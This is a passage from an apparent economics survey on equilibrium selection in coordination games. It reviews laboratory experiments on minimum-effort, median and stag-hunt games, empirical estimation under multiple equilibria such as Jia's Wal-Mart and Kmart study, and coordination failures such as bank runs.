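The potential gives a sharper prediction about group size. It is a single function whose changes match each player's gain from changing action. Suppose each of *n* players receives *a* times the group's minimum effort, minus *b* times their own effort. The potential is *a* times the minimum effort, minus *b* times the sum of all efforts. When one player changes effort, the others' efforts stay fixed, so the potential changes by the same amount as that player's payoff.

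The potential can be highest only where all efforts are equal, since effort above the minimum adds cost without raising the minimum. If everyone chooses e, the potential equals (a − nb)e, so it is maximised at the highest effort if a > nb and at the lowest if a < nb. Basteck and colleagues derived the same condition for global games in which a team's output depends on its least productive member.

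In the original experiment, a was 20 cents and b was 10 cents. With 14 players, nb is 140 cents, which is above a, so the potential selects 1. When effort is free, nb is zero and the potential selects 7. Both predictions are right. For pairs, nb is exactly 20 cents, so the potential is the same at every common effort and gives no prediction. The lack of a trend among changing pairs might be expected at such a boundary, but it is only weak evidence for using the potential to predict play.

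Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, saw this problem and chose payoffs on either side of the boundary. Pairs of students, rematched at random for ten rounds, chose any effort from 110 to 170. Each received the lower of the two efforts in cents, minus c cents per unit of their own effort. In three sessions c was 1/4, and in three others it was 3/4. At either cost, the best reply is to match the partner's effort, so every common effort is an equilibrium, including the lowest and the highest. Later sessions used groups of three.

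The table lists these results with those of the original experiment. Effort runs from 1 to 7 in the first four rows and from 110 to 170 in the last four.

| Players | nb/a | Highest potential | Where play went |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 | 7 to 8 | Lowest effort | 72% at the lowest by round ten |
| 14 to 16, free effort | 0 | Highest effort | 96% at the highest by round five |
| Changing pairs | 1 | All equal | No clear trend |
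| Fixed pairs | 1 | All equal | 90% at the highest within seven rounds |
| Changing pairs, cost 1/4 | 1/2 | Highest effort | Average of 159 |
| Changing pairs, cost 3/4 | 3/2 | Lowest effort | Average of 126 |
| Changing threes, cost 1/10 | 3/10 | Highest effort | Settled at the top |
| Changing threes, cost 1/2 | 3/2 | Lowest effort | Close to 129 |

I think the fifth and sixth rows are the most informative. First-round efforts averaged close to the middle of the range at both costs, with no significant difference between them. By the last three rounds, every choice in the low-cost sessions was above 140, and almost every choice in the high-cost sessions was below it. Payoff dominance predicts 170 at both costs, and a theory in which players start somewhere and then match what they last saw also predicts no difference. Of the views considered here, only the one based on the potential correctly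 predicts that effort is higher when the cost is lower.

Goeree and Holt's three-player groups also help explain an older result. Knez and Camerer found in 1994 that coordination got much worse when groups grew from two players to three. They suggested that a third player complicates beliefs, because people must now consider what the others think about each other. But their cost ratio was 1/2, so adding the third player also raised nb/a from 1 to 3/2. At a cost of 1/10, Goeree and Holt's groups of three easily reached the top.

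### Why averages stop short of the extremes

The potential still predicts the wrong level, 170 or 110, whereas the pairs stopped at about 159 and 126. Goeree and Holt ran two further sessions of twenty rounds to see whether play was still moving towards 170 or 110, and found no such movement after the sixth or seventh round.

They argue that people make errors, and make fewer when errors reduce their payoff more. Raising effort slightly raises the minimum only if the partner's effort is higher still. With a cost of 1/4, this is worth doing if the chance of a higher partner is above 1/4. If everyone were near 170, that chance would be small for a player already close to the top, so the last few steps up would gain or lose little, and errors there would do little harm. Errors by some players then give the others a reason to choose lower effort.

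Goeree and Holt estimated the size of these errors from the last rounds of the pairs. Their model gives averages of 154 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost, compared with observed averages of 159 and 126. It fits partly because the estimate came from the same data. They then used that estimate for groups of three, predicting 154 at the low cost and 129 at the high cost. The high-cost prediction was close, but in the low-cost session everyone chose 170 after the seventh round and the errors disappeared.

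Early play also affected where sessions ended. Of the three high-cost sessions with pairs, one ended at an average effort of 112 and the others at 131 and 135. In the session that ended at 112, efforts were unusually low in the first three rounds, which presumably made players more pessimistic. The model does not account for such differences between sessions with the same payoffs.

Effort costs can matter even without learning. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) discusses an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt in which pairs played once, again choosing efforts from 110 to 170. When effort cost 0.1 per unit, players coordinated well at 170. When it cost 0.9, about half chose 110. The paper suggests that players limit regret, the most they could lose by not having matched their partner. With a cost c, a player at effort e could waste c(e − 110) by choosing too high or lose (1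 − c)(170 − e) by choosing too low. These are equal at e = 170 − 60c, which is 164 at the low cost and 116 at the high one. Limiting regret can therefore explain, without equilibrium theory, why people start near the top in one game and near the bottom in the other. The costs of 1/4 and 3/4 were less extreme, which may be why they made no clear difference to the first round.

### Groups that depend on their middle member

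The results are very different when payoffs depend on the group's median effort rather than its minimum. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, tested median games, mostly with groups of nine. In the main version, a player earned 60 cents plus 10 cents times the median, minus 5 cents times the squared distance between their own effort and the median. A player who takes the median as given does best by matching it, so any common effort from 1 to 7 is again an equilibrium. Each player's equilibrium payoff rises from 70 cents when everyone chooses 1 to $1.30 when everyone chooses 7.

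Players earn more in higher equilibria of this game, but the welfare theorem does not apply because spillovers are not always positive. A player who chooses 1 earns 70 cents if the median is 1 and loses 50 cents if it is 7.

Payoff dominance favours 7, but a player who wants the best guaranteed payoff should choose 3, which never earns less than 50 cents. Choosing 7 can lose $1.10. In the first round, only 15 per cent chose 7. That round almost entirely determined what happened afterwards. Goeree and Holt note that the median never changed in any of the twelve sessions. All six groups that played the main version ended at inefficient equilibria.

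This is the clearest laboratory support for the view that the starting point determines which equilibrium players reach. The groups had the same payoffs but different first medians, and they ended at different equilibria. Neither the greatest nor the least equilibrium would have been a good forecast. But history can't help predict the first round, where the details of the payoffs matter. In another version, any player who missed the median earned nothing, however small the miss. Choosing 7 was then no riskier than choosing any other effort that might miss, and 52 per cent chose it.

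The starting point holds in the median game but not in the minimum game, which Crawford attributes to small differences in how people respond to the same history. If every player matches the last announced number in each round, except for a 5 per cent chance of going lower, the minimum in a group of fifteen falls in 54 per cent of rounds. In a group of nine, the median falls only if at least five players go lower at once, which happens about once in 30,000 rounds. A few players choosing higher numbers can't reverse a fall in the minimum, because it rises only when every player chooses a number above it.

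The same explanation fits the results for pairs with changing partners. At the original payoffs, raising effort by one level is worthwhile if the partner is more likely than not to choose a higher level than the player's current one. When partners are random, the best reply is therefore the median effort of the whole population, even though each pair's payoffs depend on its minimum. The median moves little, which would explain why effort in these pairs also changed little.

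In Crawford's estimates, players are very unsure of each other at first, and this uncertainty then falls steadily to zero. By then it has moved the group to an outcome, and the group stays there. In the models of rare mistakes, by contrast, mistakes never stop, and the starting point eventually no longer affects play. Ten rounds are far too few for that to happen, but they are enough for fifteen people to reach the least equilibrium without communicating.

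Crawford also tested how well Harsanyi and Selten's theory predicted first-round choices. With priority for payoff dominance, it predicted 31 per cent of choices in the large minimum-effort groups and 37 per cent in pairs, compared with 14 per cent for random guessing. Without that priority, the theory relies on risk dominance and related devices, and it predicted 2 and 17 per cent respectively. In the large groups, however, risk dominance better predicted where play ended up.

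### How well risk dominance does with two actions

The stag hunt, a game with two players and two actions, has the most evidence. Each player chooses to hunt stag or hare, and hunting stag succeeds only if both choose it, which gives the best outcome. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pools data on 970 players and 18 sets of payoffs from eight earlier experiments that did not let players talk or keep the same partner throughout. It also reports a new experiment in which people played sixteen such games at once.

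Their main measure, the size of stag's basin of attraction, is the highest probability of the other player choosing hare at which stag is still a best reply. In Aumann's example it would be 1/8 for the better equilibrium, because a player needs to be at least 7/8 sure that the other will choose that equilibrium's action. Stag is risk-dominant if its basin is larger than one half.

In the pooled data, most players chose stag by the eighth round in both games where stag was risk-dominant. But where hare was risk-dominant, the share choosing stag ranged from 0% to 100% across sessions. In some games in the new experiment, only a minority chose the risk-dominant action. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that risk dominance of stag is neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to choose it.

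One finding held up in both the old data and the new. The larger stag's basin of attraction, the more people choose stag. This partly supports the theory of small uncertainty, because the losses from guessing wrong affect choices in the direction it predicts. But the share choosing stag rises gradually with the size of the basin, without the abrupt change the theory predicts when the basin passes one half.

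Some of the remaining variation came from the setting. In the pooled experiments with a basin of 0.2, people chose stag more often if they could expect to meet the same partner more times. With basins of intermediate size, they chose it less often when they played many games at once. Risk aversion seems to explain little, since behaviour was much the same when some experimenters paid in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, a method meant to make people indifferent to risk.

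In 2000, however, Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio had people play a sequence of stag hunts in which the payoffs and action names changed every round. Players could not simply repeat the action that had worked before, so they had to find a rule that carried over from game to game. They most often adopted payoff dominance rather than risk dominance.

### Testing the global game itself

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared the two predictions in a game modelled on a currency crisis. Players chose between a safe payment and an attack that paid only if enough of them joined in. In some sessions everyone knew the payoff from a successful attack, and in others each player saw it with a small private error. In theory, the game has a single equilibrium only when players see the payoff with private error.

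People behaved much the same whether the payoff was common knowledge or they had only private information about it. They settled on cutoffs, attacking when the payoff was high enough and otherwise taking the safe payment. With common knowledge, the cutoffs lay between the global-game and payoff-dominance predictions, so players attacked more readily than the global game predicts. With private information, the cutoffs were closer to the global-game prediction. In the ten-player investment example, the common-knowledge result would correspond to a cutoff between a cost of 4.5 and a cost of 9.

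Changes in the payoffs moved the cutoffs in the direction that the global game predicts. Behaviour was no less predictable when everyone had the same information, although in theory several equilibria survive in that case. These results are encouraging for predicting how a change in payoffs will affect behaviour, and they do not depend on small private errors in players' information. The observed cutoffs lay between the global-game prediction, which was too cautious, and the payoff-dominant prediction, which was too optimistic.

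### Getting out of a bad equilibrium

Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, studied whether groups that fall into the least equilibrium can get out of it. They used a minimum-effort game framed as work in a firm. Raising the reward for coordination led to higher effort, but a large increase raised effort no more than a small one. Once players had coordinated on higher effort, cutting the reward had little effect.

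This is hard to reconcile with any theory that predicts the outcome from current payoffs alone. If play settled on the equilibrium that maximises the potential, the size of the pay increase should matter, at least when only the larger increase makes the high equilibrium the maximiser, and a large enough cut should undo the gain. The change in pay seems instead to have given everyone a common occasion to try again. That fits the view that the outcome depends on where play starts, if we add that a visible event can create a new start.

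Success can carry over from other games too. Devetag reported in 2005 that groups that had played efficiently in a game requiring only a critical mass of participants mostly went on to reach the best equilibrium of a seven-level minimum-effort game. Cason, Savikhin and Sheremeta found in 2012 that good outcomes in a median-effort game influenced play in a later minimum-effort game. Success did not carry over for the students who played with free effort: 96 per cent of them chose 7, but their choices fell to 1 once effort had a cost. Perhaps they learned little from their earlier success, since choosing 7 for free is no evidence that someone will choose it at a cost.

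Communication before play often helps players reach the better equilibrium. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and colleagues used a stag hunt in which hare was risk-dominant. Without communication, players overwhelmingly chose hare. When both players could first announce what they intended to do, they reached the better equilibrium, in which both choose stag. An announcement by only one player was not always enough. These results support the coalition-proofness argument, at least for two players.

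Charness tested Aumann's objection to such promises in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000) by varying whether players sent their message before or after choosing an action. Messages were usually effective when sent before the choice, contrary to what Aumann's argument suggests, but much less effective when sent after it. One would expect this difference from Farrell's reply to Aumann.

Larger groups need more help to coordinate well. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015) used a minimum-effort game in which the benefits of coordinating were low relative to the losses from failing to, and groups without a leader converged to the worst equilibrium. In the simulated firms of Brandts and Cooper (2005), in *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, employees always failed to coordinate unless a manager intervened. Managers could then raise pay or send messages, and messages worked better. Le Lec, Rydval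 and Matthey (2014), in *Efficiency and Punishment in a Coordination Game*, let players pay to punish one another after each round. Most groups had coordinated badly before punishment was allowed, and efficiency rose substantially once it was.

Auctioning the right to play can also lead groups to the best equilibrium. In a 1993 experiment that Crawford describes, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had groups of 18 people bid each round for nine places in the median-effort game. In all eight groups, the price rose to a level that players could recover only in the best equilibrium, and they were playing that equilibrium within three to five rounds. All six groups that had played without an auction ended with a worse outcome.

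Part of the auction's effect may be selection, because the most optimistic people bid the most. Crawford thinks that selection alone would have achieved much less. A player who sees eight others pay the auction price can also infer that they expect to earn it back, and so must be planning to choose 7. Their bids are stronger evidence than a promise would be, because anyone who paid that price without planning to choose 7 would lose money. Payoff dominance predicted play best in this experiment, although players who had no auction and could not communicate had consistently missed the best equilibrium in the same game.

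### Games with only one equilibrium

Another kind of experiment asks whether strategic complementarities help people to find an equilibrium at all. Chen and Gazzale, in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?* (2004), used a game in which one player's production harms the other. Before production starts, each names a price for the harm, from 0 to 40, and both pay a penalty if the prices differ. The first player always does best to match the second. The second player's best price depends on how heavy their own penalty is:

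| Second player's penalty | Best price if the first player names p | Complementarities? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 − p/2 | No |
| 18 | Between 15.2 and 16.6 | Just short |
| 20 | 16 | Yes, at the threshold |
| 40 | 12 + p/4 | Yes |

At every penalty, the only equilibrium is for both players to name 16. Players who always gave the best reply to the last price would gradually reach this equilibrium in all four versions, but Milgrom and Roberts's theorem, which covers many more ways of learning, applies only to the last two.

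Over 60 rounds with changing partners, play came significantly closer to the equilibrium when the penalty was 18, 20 or 40 than when there was no penalty. Results for those three penalties were similar. The small gap between 18 and 20 makes sense because at 18 the second player's best price hardly depends on the first player's, so a wrong guess does little harm. Complementarity helps people learn, but play doesn't change sharply at the exact point where the game starts to meet the definition.

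This is good evidence for treating the greatest and least equilibria as limits on behaviour. Because the two coincide here, the evidence doesn't help us choose which to predict, and Chen and Gazzale leave that question to other experiments.

A 1998 experiment by Cox and Walker bears on whether the greatest or least equilibrium should be the prediction. Pairs of players acted as firms choosing quantities. In one version, the only equilibrium was stable and had both firms producing, and players reached it after a few rounds. The other version had an unstable interior equilibrium and two equilibria at the boundaries. If the order on one firm's quantities is reversed, as in the Cournot duopoly discussed earlier, the boundary equilibria are the greatest and the least. The firms prefer different ones, so neither payoff-dominates the other. Players did not settle on either of them.

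## How much the choice matters in estimated models

Unlike an experimenter, an economist who studies a real market usually sees only what people did and has to infer the payoffs. If the game has several equilibria, the same behaviour can imply different payoffs, depending on which equilibrium people were playing. Many applied papers assume it was the greatest or the least.

### Why the data are not enough

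Graham and Pelican (2023), in *Scenario Sampling for Large Supermodular Games*, use the example of two friends who each decide whether to go to a concert. Some people would go alone, some would go only with their friend, and some would never go. If both friends would go only with the other, then both going and both staying home are equilibria.

Suppose a quarter of people would go even if their friend didn't, half would go only with their friend, a quarter would never go, and friends' tastes are independent. Then both friends go in 5/16 of pairs, exactly one goes in 2/16, and neither goes in 5/16. In the other 4/16, each would go only with the other, so either both go or neither does, and the payoffs don't determine which. The share of pairs in which both go can therefore be anywhere from 5/16 to 9/16. Economists usually estimate the payoffs by choosing those that make the observed behaviour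 most likely, or that bring the predictions closest to it. To use either method, they must first add a rule for what happens in the last 4/16 of pairs.

The rule affects the estimates. Suppose the economist observes that both friends go in 9/16 of pairs, one goes in 2/16 and neither goes in 5/16. The two extremal rules lead to these conclusions:

| Assumed equilibrium | Would go alone | Would go only with friend | Would never go |
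|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Least | 44% | 42% | 14% |

Under the least equilibrium, two hesitant friends always stay at home, so the economist has to attribute high attendance to people's own liking for concerts. Both rows reproduce the data exactly, and more data of the same kind could not show which is right. But if everyone had to go alone, 25 per cent would go according to the first row and 44 per cent according to the second.

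### Why economists choose the extremes

The extremal equilibria are convenient because every supermodular game has them, and an economist can find them by descending from the highest profile and climbing from the lowest, without searching all the profiles. In a game with two actions, each player switches at most once on the way, so a game with 500 players takes at most 500 rounds. Speed matters because the economist has to solve the game again for every set of payoffs she considers. Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran (*Quantifying Equilibrium Network Externalities in the ACH Banking Industry*, 2003) could solve for about 100,000 equilibria of a model of electronic payments in three seconds.

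When players have many levels to choose from, the greatest and least equilibria are no longer the easiest to find. Suppose two firms each choose one of a million prices. One can find an equilibrium by starting with the middle price for the first firm, working out the second firm's best reply, and then working out the first firm's best reply to that. If that last reply is higher than the middle price, there is an equilibrium above it; if lower, there is one below. Each round rules out half the remaining prices, so about twenty rounds are enough.

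This method may find any of the equilibria. Suppose each firm's best reply is always one step below the other's price, except at the lowest price, which it matches. The lowest price is then the only equilibrium. Now suppose each firm's best reply is also to match the other at one higher price. That price becomes the greatest equilibrium, but the best replies to all other prices are unchanged. A search for the greatest equilibrium may therefore have to check the prices one by one.

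Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2020) prove general results of this kind in *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria*. If the players' actions have d components in all, with N levels each, a known method finds some equilibrium in about (log N)^d steps, while finding the greatest or the least can take about d × N steps. When N is extremely large and a short program computes the best replies, finding either extreme is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known ones. The extremes are therefore quick to compute when each action has few levels, as in the models below, but not in every supermodular game.

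### Wal-Mart and Kmart

Jia (2008), in *What Happens When Wal-Mart Comes to Town*, estimated how the American discount chains Wal-Mart and Kmart chose where to open stores. The data cover 2,065 small and medium-sized counties in 1988 and 1997. In the model, a store is more profitable when its chain has other stores nearby, because they can share deliveries and advertising, and less profitable when the rival chain is in the same county.

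Each chain therefore wants fewer stores when the other has more. Jia makes the game supermodular by reversing the order on Kmart's strategies, as in the Cournot duopoly, so the greatest equilibrium is best for Wal-Mart and the least is best for Kmart.

Even one chain's best reply is hard to find, because there are more than 10^600 possible sets of counties. Jia starts with a store in every county, removes each store that lowers the chain's total profit given the others, and repeats this until nothing changes. The stores that remain include every store in the best set. Jia also starts with no stores and repeatedly adds those that raise total profit, which gives a set that lies within the best one. Jia then compares all the sets between these two. When testing a store, Jia counts the benefit from neighbouring stores twice, because the store gains from its neighbours and they gain from it.

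Jia finds the equilibrium Kmart prefers by starting with no Wal-Mart stores and letting the chains respond to each other in turn. Kmart's set of stores can only shrink after its first choice, and Wal-Mart's can only grow, so the process must stop. Starting with no Kmart stores leads to the equilibrium Wal-Mart prefers.

One of Jia's examples has two neighbouring counties, A and B. Without a rival or a neighbouring store, either chain would lose 0.2 in A and earn 0.1 in B. Each Wal-Mart store earns 0.3 more if Wal-Mart is also in the other county, but Kmart gets no such benefit. Sharing a county costs Kmart 0.6 and Wal-Mart 0.7. If Wal-Mart starts with no stores, Kmart enters only B, and Wal-Mart then stays out of both counties because it would lose 0.2 in total by entering both. If Kmart starts with no stores, Wal-Mart enters both counties and earns 0.5, and Kmart stays out. Whether A gets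 a store thus depends on which chain is in B, even though Kmart would never open in A.

Jia's main estimates assume the equilibrium Kmart prefers, because Kmart grew out of an older retailer and might have had the advantage of moving first. That reason comes from history, since the chains in the model choose all their locations at once. As a check, Jia also tried the equilibrium Wal-Mart prefers, given Wal-Mart's later success, and a regional rule that favours Wal-Mart in the South, where it began, and Kmart elsewhere. In the table below, misfit measures the distance between the predicted and observed patterns of stores, so lower is better. The other rows give the estimated effect of a rival's store on a chain's profit in the same county, in the model's own units.

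| | Kmart's favourite | Wal-Mart's favourite | Regional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit, 1988 | 120.26 | 120.77 | 136.74 |
| Misfit, 1997 | 108.68 | 105.02 | 103.90 |
| Wal-Mart's effect on Kmart, 1988 | −0.33 | −0.28 | −0.31 |
| Wal-Mart's effect on Kmart, 1997 | −0.74 | −0.77 | −0.59 |
| Kmart's effect on Wal-Mart, 1988 | −1.10 | −1.18 | −1.13 |
| Kmart's effect on Wal-Mart, 1997 | −0.68 | −0.74 | −0.59 |

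The regional rule fits best in 1997 and worst in 1988, and the two extremes fit almost equally well in 1988. Jia did not formally test whether the differences in fit could be due to chance, so these differences give little reason to prefer any of the rules. Under all three rules, the estimated harm to Kmart from competing with Wal-Mart grew between 1988 and 1997, while the estimated harm to Wal-Mart from competing with Kmart shrank.

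### What similar estimates establish

The estimates are similar because the equilibria themselves are similar. At Jia's main estimates, the two extreme equilibria differ in only 1.41 per cent of counties in 1988 and 1.58 per cent in 1997, or about 30 counties each year. All other equilibria lie between these two, so in every other county the chains' stores are the same in all equilibria. If we ignore the benefits of neighbouring stores, a county's outcome can differ between equilibria only if each chain could make a profit there alone but neither could if both entered. This was rare because the two chains did well in such different places.

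Differences in a few counties can still matter for some questions. For 1997, the model predicts 393 Kmart stores in the equilibrium most profitable for Kmart and 362 in the one most profitable for Wal-Mart, a difference of 8 per cent. Predictions about change are less sensitive to the choice of equilibrium. If Kmart's profits rose by as much as a 10 per cent larger population would raise them, its number of stores would rise by 13.1 per cent in the first equilibrium and 13.5 per cent in the second.

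Jia's results therefore support using an extremal equilibrium in this application, mainly because the choice between them makes little difference. They are not evidence that the chains played the equilibrium Kmart prefers, since data can hardly distinguish between equilibria that are nearly the same. The results also may not hold for large cities. Jia left out the most populous counties and took the chains' stores there as given, and accepts a referee's point that multiple equilibria could be more common if the model also explained those stores.

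Trying each extreme in turn also has a more general weakness, because it assumes that the same rule applies everywhere. Suppose people in two towns have the same tastes, with 25 per cent willing to go to a concert alone, 50 per cent willing to go only with their friend and 25 per cent never willing. Friends in the first town play the greatest equilibrium, and friends in the second play the least. An economist who assumes the greatest in both towns will conclude that 25 per cent of people in the first town and 14 per cent in the second are willing to go alone. One who assumes the least will put the figures at 44 and 25 per cent. Both economists will wrongly conclude that people in the first town like concerts more. Jia's regional rule partly guards against this kind of error, since it lets the favoured chain vary by region.

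### Estimating how often markets are in the best equilibrium

Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran let the equilibrium differ between markets and estimated how often each extreme equilibrium occurs. They studied the automated clearing house (ACH), an electronic alternative to paper cheques in the United States. In their 2003 draft, a payment can go through ACH only if both customers have adopted it and both their banks offer it. Banks first decide whether to offer ACH, then their customers decide whether to adopt it. Adoption by others makes adoption more valuable, so the game is supermodular and has one equilibrium that is best for everyone involved and one that is worst for everyone.

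The data cover 878 local banks in 456 small, isolated markets over eleven quarters from 1995 to 1997. The draft assumes that each market is in either its best or its worst equilibrium and stays there throughout. The estimated probability that a market is in its best equilibrium is 39 per cent.

This estimate relies on comparing markets that have one local bank with markets that have several. Several banks can each hold back because they expect the others to, but a single bank has no other local bank to wait for. If adoption varies more than observed characteristics can explain between markets with several banks, but not between markets with one, that would suggest that some of the markets with several banks are in good equilibria and others in bad ones. If markets with one bank vary just as much, unobserved differences between places are a likelier explanation. To estimate how strongly adoption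 by some affects others, Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran also use local branches of large outside banks, assuming that those banks decide about ACH without regard to local conditions.

An estimated 61 per cent of markets are in their worst equilibrium, but this makes almost no difference to the predictions. If every market were in its worst equilibrium, 79.3 per cent of banks would offer ACH, and if every market were in its best, 79.5 per cent would, a difference of about two of the 878 banks. In both cases, 24.5 per cent of customers would adopt ACH and 8.3 per cent of transactions would go through it.

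The estimated payoffs help explain why. A customer's odds of adopting are at most about 1.7 times as high when everyone else has adopted as when nobody has. This effect is too weak to create two self-fulfilling levels of customer adoption when the set of banks offering ACH is fixed, so only the banks' decisions can create several equilibria. But the banks' costs of offering ACH are so low that few wait for others to offer it.

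The draft reports a small standard error, which puts the frequency between about 38 and 40 per cent. Because the two equilibria are nearly the same, this precision probably comes largely from the model's assumptions about how unexplained differences between markets arise. The estimate also comes from a version of the model that changed before publication. In the published article of the same title, Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran (2006) distinguish payments that require the recipient to have adopted ACH from those, such as wages, that the recipient can accept passively, and they use a different estimation method. The draft found that subsidies to banks would do very little, whereas the article concludes that larger subsidies to banks, together with moderate ones to customers, could raise welfare significantly. Jia cites Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran's later work as also finding that multiple equilibria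 were not economically significant, so that conclusion seems to have survived the changes.

### Assuming the least equilibrium

Graham and Pelican assume the least equilibrium in games with far more players, such as teenagers deciding whether to smoke. They find this most natural in "opt in" games, where everyone starts without the habit or the technology, and suggest the greatest for "opt out" games. The choice therefore depends on where play begins, so justifying it requires evidence about the starting point.

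Their method also needs an extremal equilibrium to keep the calculation manageable. To find how likely the observed behaviour is, they have to consider every combination of tastes for which it would be the least equilibrium. Two friends have nine possible combinations of tastes, and three have 64. They handle this by drawing tastes at random, one person at a time, in a way that always leads to the observed behaviour.

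Suppose two friends, Ademaro and Brunhilde, both went to the concert. The method first draws Brunhilde's taste from those of people who would go with a friend, whether or not they would also go alone. If she would go alone, Ademaro can be anyone willing to join her. If she would go only with him, he must be willing to go alone, because otherwise both would have stayed at home in the least equilibrium. In a larger group, the method uses the climb from the lowest profile to find who would still go if the next person were certain to stay at home. It then weights the draws to correct for drawing only tastes that fit the observed choices.

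Graham and Pelican apply this to the village of Nyakatoke, where 116 households each decide which of the others to link with, making more than 13,000 decisions in all. The least equilibrium is harder to justify here than for a new technology, because the households did not all start without links on a known date.

### Using both extremes as bounds

In every equilibrium, each player's action is a best reply, so an economist who does not want to choose an equilibrium can use only the inequalities this implies. *Moment Inequalities and Their Application* (Pakes, Porter and colleagues, 2014) sets out conditions under which such inequalities are enough for estimation.

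In the concert example, both friends go in 9/16 of pairs, so both going must be an equilibrium in at least 9/16 of pairs. Neither goes in 5/16, so both staying at home must be an equilibrium in at least 5/16. Together with the 2/16 of pairs in which exactly one friend goes, these limits imply that between 25 and 44 per cent of people would go alone. The ends of this range are the estimates from the greatest and the least equilibrium. But estimating a model once with each extreme does not always give valid bounds. In the example of the two towns, the true difference in tastes was zero, but the two rules gave differences of 11 and 19 percentage points.

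Bounds can also take a long time to compute. Jia considered such methods and rejected them because estimating the model once took more than a day, and repeating it 300 times to measure the uncertainty would have taken about a year. To make the computation easier, Otsu, Pesendorfer and colleagues later replaced an infinite-dimensional search with an equivalent finite-dimensional one, which they used to find the range of newspapers' marginal costs consistent with the data.

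Wang (2024), in *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria*, uses bounds on welfare to choose a policy. A planner wants to encourage households in Indian villages to take up microfinance and must decide which ones to tell about it. Wang estimates the households' payoffs from their past choices, then calculates the range of total welfare that informing a given set of households could produce in equilibrium. The planner wants the set with the highest lower bound, which is a form of worst-case selection. There are too many sets to compare, so Wang's algorithm adds one household at a time, always the one that raises the lower bound most.

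The method requires strategic complementarities, which Wang found in only 16 of the 43 villages. In those 16, the method raised estimated welfare by an average of 116 per cent over the choice of households made by the organisation that ran the programme. The worst equilibrium under Wang's policy was also better than the best equilibrium under the organisation's. If the estimated payoffs are right, Wang's policy is better whichever equilibria the households play, and the planner does not need a selection rule to compare the two policies.

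Wang also found that whether a village has several equilibria can depend on which households the planner informs. This makes the results of Jia and of Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran less reassuring, since they found the greatest and least equilibria close together mostly under conditions like those in their data. A new policy can move the two further apart, so an economist who predicts its effects from one should also calculate the other.

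## What the choice means for coordination failures

A government facing a slump or a banking crisis must judge which equilibrium people are in before choosing a remedy. If a better equilibrium exists, changing what people expect of each other may be enough to move them to it. If they are already in the best equilibrium, the government can improve matters only by changing their payoffs.

### Two explanations for a slump

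In *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, Cooper and John (1988) compared several different-looking models of underemployment. In one, a worker's effort produces more when others work hard. In another, people produce only if they expect to find a trading partner, and in a third, firms sell more when other firms pay out more income. All the models combine strategic complementarities with positive spillovers, so they can have equilibria with high and low activity, and everyone prefers the high one. Cooper and John call the low equilibrium a coordination failure because nobody gains by expanding alone, although all would gain by expanding together.

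The search model shows how a coordination failure differs from another cause of low activity. Suppose costs are cubic and the model's two equilibria are efforts of 0 and 1. If traders at 0 merely come to expect an effort of 1 from each other, they will choose it.

When effort is at 1, changing the traders' expectations cannot help. They would all be better off at an effort of 2, but none would keep to it, because each ignores how their own effort benefits the others. A subsidy of 2 per unit of effort, funded by a fixed tax on everyone, would make 2 the only equilibrium. If the government later withdrew the subsidy, effort would fall back to 1, but not to 0.

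An economist who observes low activity cannot tell from that alone whether the cause is people's tastes or technology, or their expectations. Assuming the greatest equilibrium rules out expectations as the cause, while assuming the least equilibrium allows them.

Complementarity also magnifies shocks, so a deep slump need not be a bad equilibrium. In Cooper and John's example with two industries, the people in each spend half their income on the other's product, so each industry's output is a fixed amount plus half the other's output. If the fixed amount falls from 10 to 9, each industry's output falls from 20 to 18. There is only one equilibrium for each fixed amount, because a second would require one industry's output to respond at least one for one to the other's over some range, and here it responds by only half.

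Clerc and Dos Santos Ferreira (2024) write in *Imperfect coordination in DSGE models* that coordination failures have been hard to build into mainstream macroeconomic models. A model with several equilibria gives no forecast until the economist adds a rule for choosing among them.

### A bank run as the bad equilibrium

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gives the best-known example of curing a coordination failure by changing expectations. Suppose 100 people each deposit 1 in a bank. The bank's investments return 2 per unit after two years, but only 1 if the bank has to end them after one year. A quarter of the depositors will need their money after one year, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises 1.2 to anyone who withdraws then, and those who wait share whatever is left.

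If only the 25 people in need withdraw, the bank pays them 30 in total. The other 70 units grow to 140, so each person who waited gets about 1.87. But if everyone tries to withdraw after a year, the bank can raise only 100, which pays 83 people, and anyone who waited would get nothing. So everyone running is also an equilibrium. If leaving money in the bank counts as the higher action, the run is the least equilibrium.

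This game is not quite supermodular, because once the bank cannot pay everyone in the queue, each further withdrawal makes joining it less rewarding. But joining is still better than waiting, so best replies move in the same direction as in a supermodular game.

Diamond and Dybvig do not predict which equilibrium will occur. A bad earnings report, a run on another bank or even sunspots could start a run if everyone sees the signal and expects others to act on it. People may still deposit money in the bank if they think a run is unlikely enough.

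The bank can protect itself by announcing that it will stop paying after, say, 40 withdrawals. It would then have 52 units left, which would grow to 104 and give about 1.73 to each of the other 60 depositors. Since that is more than the 1.2 paid for withdrawing early, nobody who can wait has a reason to run, and the bank never has to stop paying. This works perfectly only if the bank knows how many people will need their money. If the number could be 25 or 45, a limit of 40 will leave some people in need without cash when it is 45.

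Deposit insurance avoids this problem because a government can tax people after they have withdrawn, whereas a bank must pay each customer before it knows how many others will withdraw. If the number of people who need their money early is predictable, the insurance costs nothing, because depositors who trust the promise do not run and the government never has to pay. This removes the bad equilibrium without the extra payments that Winter's firm had to make to its workers.

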